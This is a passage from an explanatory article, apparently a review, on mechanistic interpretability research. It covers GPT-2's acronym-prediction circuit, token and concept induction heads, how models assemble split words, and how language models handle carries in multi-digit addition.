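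Patching heads one at a time identified four that matter for predicting all three letters: 8.11 (layer 8, head 11), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. Patching them lowered the score more for the third letter than for the first. García-Carrasco and colleagues think this is because the two correct letters already in the text make the model more confident, so patching can lower the score further.

The second alteration replaces the words before the current one. The first letter has no previous words, so this changes nothing. For the second and third letters, patching had a much smaller effect than it did after changing the current word, and the effect was spread over many components. Information about the previous word's capital first moves to the current word's capital, mainly through heads 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2, and then to the last position, mainly through heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10. In the published version,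 the plots' colour scales, which roughly indicate the effect sizes, run to 2 for patches to individual heads after a change of the current word. After a change of the previous words, they run to only 0.5 for heads at the last position and 0.1 for heads at the current word's capital.

The third alteration kept all the words and replaced the letters inside the bracket. Patching the last position then lowered the score at every layer, and by more than changing the previous words had. The model therefore relies on the preceding letter of the acronym to predict the next one.

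### Two paths for the previous letter

García-Carrasco and colleagues call the four main heads letter movers. At the last position, these heads attend to the current word's capital and copy its letter to the output. Heads 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2 are "fuzzy" previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, though not always exactly. The eighth head, 5.8, carries information about the words to the last position. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses this circuit as a reference case for automated interpretability, labels 5.8 an "information bridge" head.

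When predicting the third letter after "CK", the model can get the previous letter, K, by two routes. The text route, described in the previous section, reads K directly from the text inside the bracket. The internal route gets K from the word "Knee", through the previous-token heads and then through heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10. García-Carrasco and colleagues think the model relies more on the text route because reading a letter it has just written is much easier than recovering it from the words.

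When two paths carry the same information, patching one leaves the other intact, so the effect of each patch may understate how much the model could do with that path. In indirect object identification, backup heads similarly made the name movers seem less important than they were.

The patches also don't show how the internal route helps. García-Carrasco and colleagues treat both paths as carrying the same information, the identity of the previous letter. But a previous-token head also copies information about "Knee" to the capital of "Lender". A letter mover with K at its own position could use this information to find the right word, by attending to the capital that follows a word starting with K. Language models continue repeated passages in a similar way, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. If this is how the letter mover works, it would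 compare information from the two paths, and the model would need both. Changing the previous words has only a small effect, which is evidence against a strict version of this idea, though the model could also use position when the comparison fails.

### What the letter movers copy

Head 8.11 has the clearest attention pattern. On average, it attends from the last position mostly to the capital letter of the word whose letter comes next. The three other letter movers have noisier patterns. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to the end of the previous word, which fits the second role that patching revealed for 10.10.

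Attention shows where a head takes information from, but not what it writes. The researchers used the model's weights alone to find out what a head writes. They took the initial vector of each capital letter, passed it through the matrices that determine the head's output, and converted the result into logits. These logits are what the head would contribute if it attended fully to that letter. In a grid of the logits with input letters on one axis and output letters on the other, a perfect copying head would produce a bright diagonal.

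The diagonal was faint for head 8.11 alone but clear for the four letter movers added together, though only when the input letter had a space before it. In the prompt, the capitals of the words have that space and the letters inside the bracket do not, so the heads copy from the words and have little tendency to repeat letters already in the acronym. The diagonal appeared for output letters both with and without a space. The letter movers therefore seem to raise "L" in both forms, and some other part of the model must help select the form without a space.

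The method usefully doesn't depend on the 800 prompts, but it feeds each head a letter's initial vector, whereas a head in layer 8 or later actually reads a residual stream to which all the earlier layers have added. The researchers partly addressed this limitation by measuring what head 8.11 writes on real prompts. The more it attended to a word's capital, the more it raised the logit of that letter.

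### Finding the first word

When the model predicts the first letter of the acronym, it has no previous letter to use. The prompt contains three capitals, so the letter mover heads must use some other information to find the first. García-Carrasco and colleagues expected these heads to use position.

An obvious source of positional information in GPT-2 is the positional embedding, a learned vector for each position that the model adds to the token's initial vector. The researchers swapped these embeddings between the first and third capitals. If head 8.11 relied on them, its attention should have moved to the wrong word, but it hardly changed. Other swaps gave similar results, as did tests of the other letter movers.

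They then tested a less direct source of positional information, which Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed in 2023 for a four-layer model. In these experiments, a special start token precedes the prompt. Each position's attention weights add up to 1. Because the mask hides later tokens, later positions divide their attention among more tokens and generally give less to the start token. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the start token 1/3 at the first capital, 1/5 at the second and 1/7 at the third. This difference changes the head's output, which later layers can use as a sign of position.

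To test this, the researchers went through every head in the model and swapped two attention values, the one from the first capital to the start token and the one from the third capital to the start token. Some swaps lowered the score and others raised it. The researchers then made the swap in all the heads where it had lowered the score by at least 1% together, and looked at the effect on the letter movers.

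For the first letter, head 8.11's attention shifted considerably. When the researchers also swapped the positional embeddings, the average prediction changed from the first word's initial to the third word's. They changed only two numbers in each head they patched. The effect was much smaller for the second and third letters, as one would expect if the model can use the letters already written to determine its position in the acronym.

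This is good causal evidence that start-token attention helps the model find the first word, but how it helps remains unclear. Swapping the first and third capitals had a considerable effect, while swapping either with the second changed almost nothing. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that adjacent capitals are too close together for a swap to do much damage. Yet to write the first letter correctly, the model has to select the first word over both the second and the third. In the example of evenly spread attention, the first and second capitals differ by 0.13, not much less than the 0.19 between the first and third. The model may therefore have another way to tell the first two words apart.

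### Keeping only the eight heads

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head with its average over the dataset, then restored the eight heads one by one. With no heads restored, the score was negative, so some wrong letter usually had a higher logit than the right one. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the third letter's score from about −1 to 2. With all eight restored, the scores for the three letters matched or slightly exceeded the full model's.

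Averaging a head's output over the prompts preserves whatever they have in common, and these prompts all have the same layout. A head's average output at the first capital can therefore differ from its average at the third, so the ablated heads still supply information about position. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) acknowledge in a later paper that heads outside the circuit pass on some of the positional information the circuit uses. The eight heads are sufficient only with this information, and the test would probably have been harder to pass on prompts of varying length.

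The test also left the MLPs in place. The researchers had patched the MLPs and found them irrelevant, which they considered natural for a task that mainly involves moving information between positions. Patching shows whether a component carries the information that differs between two prompts. It can miss work that several MLPs share, or work that is the same for both prompts.

That later paper, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, provides evidence that the MLPs do matter. It presents a pruning method that goes through the model from the last layer to the first and permanently replaces a component with its average output if this barely changes the model's predictions. It applies the method only to the third letter. Pruning only attention heads left two heads and all the MLPs, with 99.9% accuracy. Allowing the method to remove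 MLPs too made the models much smaller, but accuracy fell to 79% on average.

The full model, with 144 heads, was about 91% accurate, so the version with two heads did better. Some of the removed heads must have been pushing towards wrong letters. A circuit that outperforms the model does the task well, but it doesn't fully explain the model's behavior, because a full explanation would have to account for the model's mistakes.

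The result also makes the count of eight heads seem less certain. Pruning heads alone recovered 20% of the eight on average, or between one and two heads, and pruning MLPs as well recovered 40%. García-Carrasco and colleagues say that some of the eight contribute very little and that two or three are enough for almost all of the performance. A head can also look important when a researcher patches in values from another prompt, even if its average output can replace it. The number of heads in the circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation and on how large an effect must be to count.

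### Later studies of the same task

Other researchers have since used the acronym circuit to test their own methods, almost always on the third letter alone. One practical reason is that single-token tasks are "most compatible with circuit analysis" (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025). In the pruning paper, the original team also used only the third letter, to make the task comparable with two others, and named multi-token prediction as future work.

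In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) again studied only the third letter, saying that the first two would add nothing relevant. The paper extends the original finding to words that are single tokens, such as "Slam", "Quick" and "Amp". The capital has no token of its own in these prompts, so the model must have learned which letter each word begins with. Heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 again had the largest effects, so three of the four letter movers also work when the letter is inside a longer token.

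The researchers then searched for words that make the model fail. Starting from a correct prompt, they used gradients to change the third word until the model predicted the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 such cases. Compared with the original prompts, these cases heavily overrepresented words with A and, to a lesser extent, words with S. In both groups, head 10.10 contributed most to the error by promoting the letter Q. The head usually behaves as its label "letter mover" suggests, but it makes systematic mistakes for some letters.

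Automated searches have recovered parts of the circuit. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to remove unnecessary connections from GPT-2 small, then applied it to tasks it had not seen in training. For prompts such as "The Federal Reserve Board (FR", the program kept 491 of about 32,000 connections, which included seven of the circuit's eight heads. Removing these connections destroyed the behaviour, and a random set of the same size could not reproduce it. The overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because 491 connections could also involve many heads outside the circuit. Two established search methods needed only about 100 connections to reproduce more than 90% of the behaviour on Khadka's measure. The example prompt also names a well-known institution, whereas the original study avoided well-known acronyms in case the model had memorised them.

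Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S³martCirc*, recovered four of the eight heads with a method that also labels each component "passthrough" if it moves information with little change, or "functional" if it transforms it. The label depends on how much the component changes the similarities between the tokens' vectors. As the researchers had expected, the method labelled 1.0 as passthrough and 11.4 as functional. It also labelled 10.10 as functional, but it labelled 8.11, the strongest letter mover in the original ablation test, as passthrough. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to heads having several functions. The categories may also contribute, since copying a letter unchanged could fit either one.

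Zheng and colleagues also ran their search on two newer models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Removing 12 components from Qwen3 reduced accuracy on the third letter by 100%, and removing about 47 from Llama reduced it by 57%. Both models also seem to depend on a small set of components for this task, but the experiment does not show whether they contain letter movers that work like those in GPT-2.

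The heads are not specific to acronyms. Wang and colleagues had already identified 9.9 as a name mover, and 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, in the circuit for indirect object identification. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which works out what heads do from their weights, gives 8.11 a score of 0.88 in its discussion of heads that copy names. The way the model combines these general copying heads, and the position from which it uses them, are probably specific to acronyms.

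### One circuit or three

In the original study, García-Carrasco and colleagues scored each letter separately, given the correct earlier letters. Their design therefore amounts to three single-token studies on the same prompts, each of which could be done without the other two.

The results suggest that GPT-2 uses one circuit to predict all three letters. The same four letter movers matter at every position, and restoring a single set of eight heads restores all three predictions. A study of the third letter alone could not have ruled out different heads for each letter. The model seems to repeat one copying operation, and the letter from one pass helps direct the same heads to the right word in the next.

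The first letter fits this description only partly. Predicting it uses the letter movers, but there is no earlier letter or word for the two paths to carry information about. Heads 4.11, 1.0, 2.2 and 5.8 were included in the circuit because of their role in predicting the second and third letters. For the first letter, attention to the start token partly fills the role that the previous letter has in later predictions. The three predictions therefore share a copying stage but differ in how the model selects the word.

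The ablation test can't make this distinction more precise, because it restores each head at all positions at once. It does not show, for example, whether the third letter needs head 8.11 only at the last position or also at the bracket. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a way to divide prompts into meaningful spans, so that a search can treat each span separately. This would be easy with the acronym prompts, since every token already has a fixed role, and it would show which connections the three letters share.

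The patching experiments suggest that GPT-2 looks up each letter only when predicting it, rather than preparing later letters in advance. When the researchers changed the second word and scored the second letter, they patched every position, including the bracket where the model had predicted the first letter. They describe the information as moving from the word's capital to the position where the model uses it, without passing through the bracket. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model could store a copy of the letter at the bracket without depending on it while the word itself is available.

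The average accuracy across the three letters is also a poor measure of how often GPT-2 gets the whole acronym right. If the first two letters were as accurate as the third, at 91%, and errors were independent, GPT-2 would write the complete acronym correctly about 75% of the time. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge. In its letter puzzles, a three-letter answer counts as correct only when all three letters rank first. One puzzle requires the model to replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet and leave the others unchanged. With two examples in the prompt, a Gemma model got the first letter right 23.6% of the time and the third 100% of the time, so it can't have got the whole answer right more than 23.6% of the time.

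Testing the loop would require letting the model continue from its own output. Suppose an intervention makes GPT-2 begin the acronym for "The Cane Knee Lender" with K instead of C. If the letter movers rely on the last letter written, the model should write L next, skipping a word. If they rely mainly on position, it should write K again. The original experiment with changed letters used B and J, which match no word in the prompt. The drop in score shows that the model uses the letters it has written, but it doesn't show which letter the model writes next when one of them matches the wrong word.

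## Copying words and names that are split into several tokens

GPT-2 finds each letter of an acronym in a different word, so it makes sense to look the letters up one at a time. But when a tokenizer splits a single word into several tokens, the meaning belongs to the whole word. For example, "waxwing", the name of a bird, may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A model that copies "waxwing" from earlier in the text could copy the three tokens in three separate steps, or retrieve the word once and then write out its tokens.

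### Copying one token at a time

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The model can predict C by finding the earlier B and copying the token that followed it, which is called induction. An induction head at the second B attends to C and raises the probability that C comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each position about the token before it. The induction head attends to C because C's position contains the information that B came before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how these two kinds of heads are sufficient for induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. The mechanism in larger models is more complex.

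Researchers usually find induction heads by giving a model N random tokens twice in a row. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens and this score:

I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σᵢ a(i, i − N + 1), with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1.

Here a(i, j) is a head's attention from position i to position j. The earlier copy of the current token is at position i − N, so the score measures attention to the token just after that copy. A head that attends only to that token scores 1.

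Removing the highest-scoring heads often does limited damage. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the top five induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of having seen a sequence before, depending on the model. The lowest figure came from GPT-2 large, where other components mostly compensated.

With induction alone, a model needs a separate lookup for each token of "waxwing" after the first. Copying this way works just as well for nonsense, but it can't explain translation. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" have different tokens, and different numbers of them, so the model has no matching token to copy.

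### Finding heads that carry a whole word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, in addition to the ordinary induction heads. They reasoned that such a head should raise the probability of a word's second token as well as its first.

Their prompts contain a sequence of random tokens x₁…xₙ followed by a name with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on. After a line break, the random tokens appear again, followed by c₁ alone. A corrupted version replaces everything before the line break with other random tokens, so the model can no longer find the name there. The researchers took one head's output at the second xₙ in the original prompt and patched it into the same position in the corrupted one. The head's concept copying score is the average, over 1,024 names, of

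P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted).

The patch is one position before c₁, while the model predicts c₂ at the position of c₁. Both prompts already contain c₁, so the test uses a forced prefix.

The token copying score comes from the same procedure with random tokens r₁, r₂ and so on in place of the name. It measures the immediate next token:

P(r₁ | patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted).

In four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which suggests two distinct roles. The researchers call the heads with high scores concept induction heads and token induction heads. The two types also tend to attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", where the model has read the complete word. But in the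 same model, the concept copying score has a correlation of only 0.44 with attention to the last token of a name, and some heads attend to both places.

A head could also raise the probability of c₂ by copying a list of upcoming tokens without representing the name as a unit. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second random token, r₂. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for names, which they consider preliminary evidence for whole-word copying. Part of the gap may come from measuring probabilities, because the same increase in logit adds more probability to a plausible token than to a very unlikely one. Once c₁ is in the text, c₂ is often already plausible, whereas r₂ is not.

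The individual effects are also very small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 14.1, scores 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, which is roughly ten times the next head's score. The researchers found most concept heads in the early-to-middle layers, but their test is biased towards those layers. A head in the last layer would always score zero because its output cannot reach later positions.

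### Removing each kind of head

The stronger evidence comes from ablating many heads together. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list with, for example, their English translations, and tested whether the model could supply the last entry. They replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over ordinary text, and used 1,024 prompts for each task. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

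| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use either route. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, although removing concept heads from OLMo also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and the researchers suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated.

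The test counts an answer as correct if its first token is right. The researchers picked the concept heads for their effect on a second token, but removing these heads made the model worse at predicting the first. This suggests that the two predictions depend on some of the same heads, as one would expect if the model retrieves the word once.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models reuse the pronoun that a text has already used for a person. It ranks heads by their effect on the pronoun's log-probability. Ablating the top 11 concept heads reduced accuracy to 0.16 in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and ablating 29 reduced it to 0.30 in Qwen-7B. These results support the idea of a concept route, but the task is to choose the right pronoun, so it doesn't test how a model writes a long word.

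Individual examples suggest that a model without its token heads may paraphrase where it would otherwise copy. Feucht and colleagues showed Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and had it write the sentence again with 32 token heads ablated. The phrase "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times", and most of the meaning survived. Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into an equivalent single line, but the other three models failed to write equivalent code. Pythia drifted away from the literary sentence altogether with 32 heads ablated, but stayed close to it with 16 ablated.

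### Moving a meaning between languages

If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should work across languages. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then patched these outputs into a prompt asking for a translation of a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese, so the patch changed which word it wrote without changing the language the prompt asked for.

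Another group, called function vector heads, can change the output language without changing the word's meaning. When the researchers patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model wrote the same word in English. The same intervention failed to switch Chinese output to Italian, so the effect depends on the language pair.

The researchers let the model write ten tokens and checked whether the output matched the expected word, so the test covers more than the first token. However, they repeated the patch at every new token. The experiment therefore shows that the heads carry the word's meaning, but it does not show that patching once, before the first token, would be enough to produce the whole word.

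The heads' weights provide separate evidence. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the matrices that determine what the top 80 concept heads write, and applied the result to the internal vectors of words in Llama-2-7b. They tested the transformed vectors on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest vector belonged to the right word in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The corresponding matrix for token heads worked better on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

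### How a model assembles a split word

A concept head can copy a whole word only if the model has already combined the word's tokens into one representation, a step called detokenization. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues found early evidence of this step in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). They trained probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of two Llama models. At the last token of a name or split word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. They interpreted the drop as a sign that the model had replaced information about the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

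They also used the drop to search for words that a model treats as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were split words or names, but it found less than 2% of the split words in the text. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model may store it in a form the probe cannot read.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace how a model assembles a word from its tokens. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially. They measured success by comparing the residual stream near the end of the model at the split word's last token with the residual stream for the intact word, using cosine similarity. Some splits worked much better than others. "Po" plus "or" reached a similarity of 0.91 with "poor",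 while "err" plus "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

Both of these words end in the same token, so any difference between them must come from the first token. The researchers patched the output of the attention heads in layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at zero) from the successful word into the failed one. This moved the result towards "poor", and over 6,409 such pairs the patch closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food", patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first token to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the token already there.

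The process takes more layers for words split into more tokens, because the middle tokens also pass information along. Patching the residual stream closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token splits and by layer 6 for six-token splits. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. Models needed 5 to 10 layers if they learn a vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, and 1 to 5 if they use rotary position encoding, which gives attention heads access to relative positions.

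Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, described the MLP stage as retrieval from an internal lexicon. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that already resembled the full word. The share of words they could read from the last token fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because scaling the MLP output up or down changed the result smoothly. But scaling the output of a lookup could also have a smooth effect, so this test doesn't settle how the MLP produces the output. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word, which brings the two accounts closer.

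### Writing a full name from one vector

Researchers can compare an artificially split word with its one-token form, but most names have no such form. Researchers can instead give the model a single internal vector and see whether it writes out the full word.

Kaplan and colleagues studied words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer always splits into several tokens. They took the residual stream at each word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model generated every token of the original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked, so the model's internal lexicon may not include them.

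Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, extended the test to names of people, places and organisations, 87% of which had at least two tokens. Instead of using a written instruction, they trained one extra vector that prompts the model to write out the name that the inserted vector represents. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When the researchers trained a new prompt vector for random three-token sequences, the best model reproduced only 9%, which suggests that models recover familiar names much better than arbitrary strings of preceding tokens.

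A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens. When the original text was also available, exact matches in the model Phi-2 rose from 64% to 93%, because the model could copy the name from that text. Morand and colleagues conclude that the vector at the last token does not generally contain the full name. A model may therefore retrieve a common name as a unit but rely on the text to spell a rare one. These experiments show only what a model can write when researchers insert the vector into a special prompt. The model may use a different mechanism when it copies names in ordinary text.

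### Drawing the boundary of a circuit

In the acronym task, the same heads seem to repeat a lookup for each letter. With a familiar word or name, the model may retrieve the whole word once, and the later predictions may differ mainly in how the model spells it out. The part of the model that retrieves "waxwing" would then belong to the circuits for both "ax" and "wing", even though it acts before the model writes either token. A study that treats the tokens as unrelated targets could count this part twice.

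The concept copying test suggests a way to find the shared part. A researcher can patch a component before the word begins and measure the effect on each later token under a forced prefix. Components that affect several tokens are candidates for the retrieval step, and those that affect only one are more likely to help with spelling. A small effect on a later token is harder to interpret because the prefix alone may predict that token, since "wax" may be as strong a cue for "wing" as "New" is for "York".

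Llama-2-7b can copy English words by either route, so a circuit for this task should include both routes, and testing the circuit requires removing both kinds of head at once.

The shared unit may even be larger than a word. If a model stores "an accountant" as one unit, its choice of "an" isn't necessarily evidence of planning. So we can't tell from the number of tokens in an answer how many separate choices the model made.

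Causal methods are still uncommon for words and names that span several tokens. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how models learn to choose between two names, repeats its behavioural test with two-token names and scores each name by the summed log-probability of its tokens. It limits its causal test to single-token names because longer names would need a separate intervention and scoring procedure.

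## Sums whose answers have several digits

Tokenisation also determines whether a sum is a single-token or a multi-token task. Llama 3 has tokens for three-digit numbers, so it answers "147 + 255 =" with the single token "402". Gemma and Mistral split numbers into single digits, so they write "4", "0" and "2" in three forward passes.

Llama 3 must therefore compute all three digits before it writes anything. Gemma only needs the "4" in its first pass and can compute the other digits in later passes.

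### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

An answer that takes one token can still require several calculations. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that write three-digit answers as one token compute each digit with its own group of MLP neurons. The models studied, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, each solved at least 99% of the test sums.

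To find the neurons for the units digit, they sorted 1,000 additions by the pair of digits in the units place. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all belong to the pair 7 + 1. A neuron that helps compute the units digit should respond similarly to these three sums and differently to sums with other pairs. The Fisher score measures this:

F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c².

Here c is a digit pair, n_c is the number of sums with that pair, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation over those sums, and μ is its mean activation over all sums. The score is high if the activation varies a lot between pairs and little within each pair. The researchers repeated the calculation for the tens and hundreds, and kept the neurons that scored above a threshold. None of the sums involved a carry.

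A high score shows only that a neuron responds to the digits, so the researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units neurons, at the last position of the prompt, with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the units digit, the model should write 573. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the intended mixed answer rose and, in brackets, how often the model gave that answer after patching. Each figure covers 200 pairs of additions.

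| Model | Units patched | Tens patched | Hundreds patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 (51%) | 22.8 (33%) | 45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.2 (24%) | 17.7 (15%) | 29.7 (33.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.8 (44%) | 42.6 (54%) | 37.4 (51.5%) |

In every case, the intended answer gained more than any other mixture of the two results. Subtraction was similar, with gains of 11 to 50 points.

However, the digits are far from completely separate. When the researchers patched the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 points. Only 31 of these went to the intended answer, and another 18 went to mixtures that took other digits from the second sum. The remaining 30 or so must have gone to answers that are not mixtures of the two results. The figures also come from the threshold that worked best for each digit.

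The groups are also large, unlike the small circuit for acronyms. Together they contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B. Some neurons respond to a recognisable property of the result, such as being even or lying between 900 and 999. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" of this kind. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of these heuristics may be parts of the calculation for one digit, since the even-number neuron belongs to the units group and the 900–999 neuron to the hundreds group.

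Baeumel and colleagues then tested whether the units neurons also pass on a carry. The units digits of 347 + 415 add up to 12. If the neurons passed on the carry, patching their activations into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 582. The model shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. They conclude that other parts of the model probably handle carries. Their selection method would have missed many of those parts, because a neuron that responds only to carries stays constant across sums that have none.

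### Why carries are hard for a model that writes from left to right

On paper, people usually add from right to left. If tᵢ is the sum of the digits in column i, counting from 0 for the units, and cᵢ is the carry into that column, the result digit sᵢ and the next carry are

sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, and cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and c₀ is 0. For 147 + 255:

| Column | Digit sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
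|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A model that writes one digit at a time has to start with the "4", which is the last digit this procedure produces. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one from the units. If the units digits were 7 and 1, the answer would start with "3". The model must therefore use the units digits before it writes the hundreds digit.

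The first digit of a sum can depend on every column to its right, whereas GPT-2 can write the first letter of an acronym without computing the second. From those columns, the model needs only the carry, not the digits it will write later, so this is a weaker requirement than forward planning.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that when a model writes a digit of a sum, it predicts the carry from only the column immediately to the right. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are, and this shortcut correctly gives "4" as the first digit. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit could be "3" or "4" depending on the units, which the shortcut ignores. The researchers assume that the model then guesses.

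The test used Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with 100 sums for each type of carry. The last two columns show how often the model got the hundreds digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Tens digits add up to | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Less than 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | Less than 9 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | More than 9 | 100% | 99% |
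| Carry from units through to hundreds | 246 + 155 | 9 | 77% | 81% |
| No carry, but tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 | 9 | 71% | 86% |

The models made almost all of their errors where the shortcut predicts them. But both models must use the units to some extent, because their accuracies on the last two types add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma. A model that ignored the units completely could not tell these two types apart. It would guess a carry equally often in both, and the two accuracies would add up to about 100%.

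Overall accuracy also broadly fits the shortcut. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut should give the right hundreds digit in 97.4% of sums, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. (With a worked example in the prompt, the models reached 98.0% and 97.5%.) Their calculation treats all 19 possible tens sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common. But 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits a model using the shortcut would have to guess in 10% of cases and would be correct about 95% of the time overall. The close match with 97.4% is therefore partly a coincidence, and Gemma does better than the shortcut allows.

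The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal values as the models write the hundreds digit. In Gemma and Mistral, the probes identified the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. This fits a short lookahead, but the units affect the hundreds digit only by producing a carry, and a model could represent that carry without representing the units digit. *Modular Arithmetic* found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, with many neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrinks after a few layers, and none for the units. That search used only sums without carries, so it could not have found a neuron that detects a carry from the units.

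Adding more numbers makes the shortcut less reliable because the carry can take more values. With four numbers, it can be as high as 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The researchers calculated that the shortcut's accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8% for four numbers and 54% for eleven. With a worked example in the prompt, Gemma got the first digit of four-number sums right about 91% of the time and Mistral about 81%.

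A short lookahead doesn't explain all the errors. Gemma got the whole answer right in only about 55% of the four-number sums. It got the units digit right in about 73%, even though that digit doesn't depend on a carry. Some of these errors may follow from mistakes earlier in the answer, but the model probably also has trouble adding a single column of four digits.

### Llama 3 and the boundary between tokens

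On the three-digit sums in the table above, Llama 3 8B got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time, including when a carry passed through all the columns. It writes the whole answer as one token, so it has to compute every carry in a single forward pass.

Llama 3 writes a six-digit answer as two tokens, so it answers 111,382 + 111,634 with "223" and then "016". Baeumel and colleagues found that it handled a carry into the first token well if the carry started in the hundreds column, immediately to the right of that token. If the carry started in the tens column and passed through a hundreds column that added up to 9, as in this example, accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply.

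Llama 3 can evidently add 382 and 634 in one pass, since it does so when asked only for that sum. But when it writes "223", it seems to use only part of that calculation. Its computation in each pass appears to depend on which token it has to produce. This would explain why it shows a short lookahead on long sums and none on short ones. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

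### Carries as a noisy estimate

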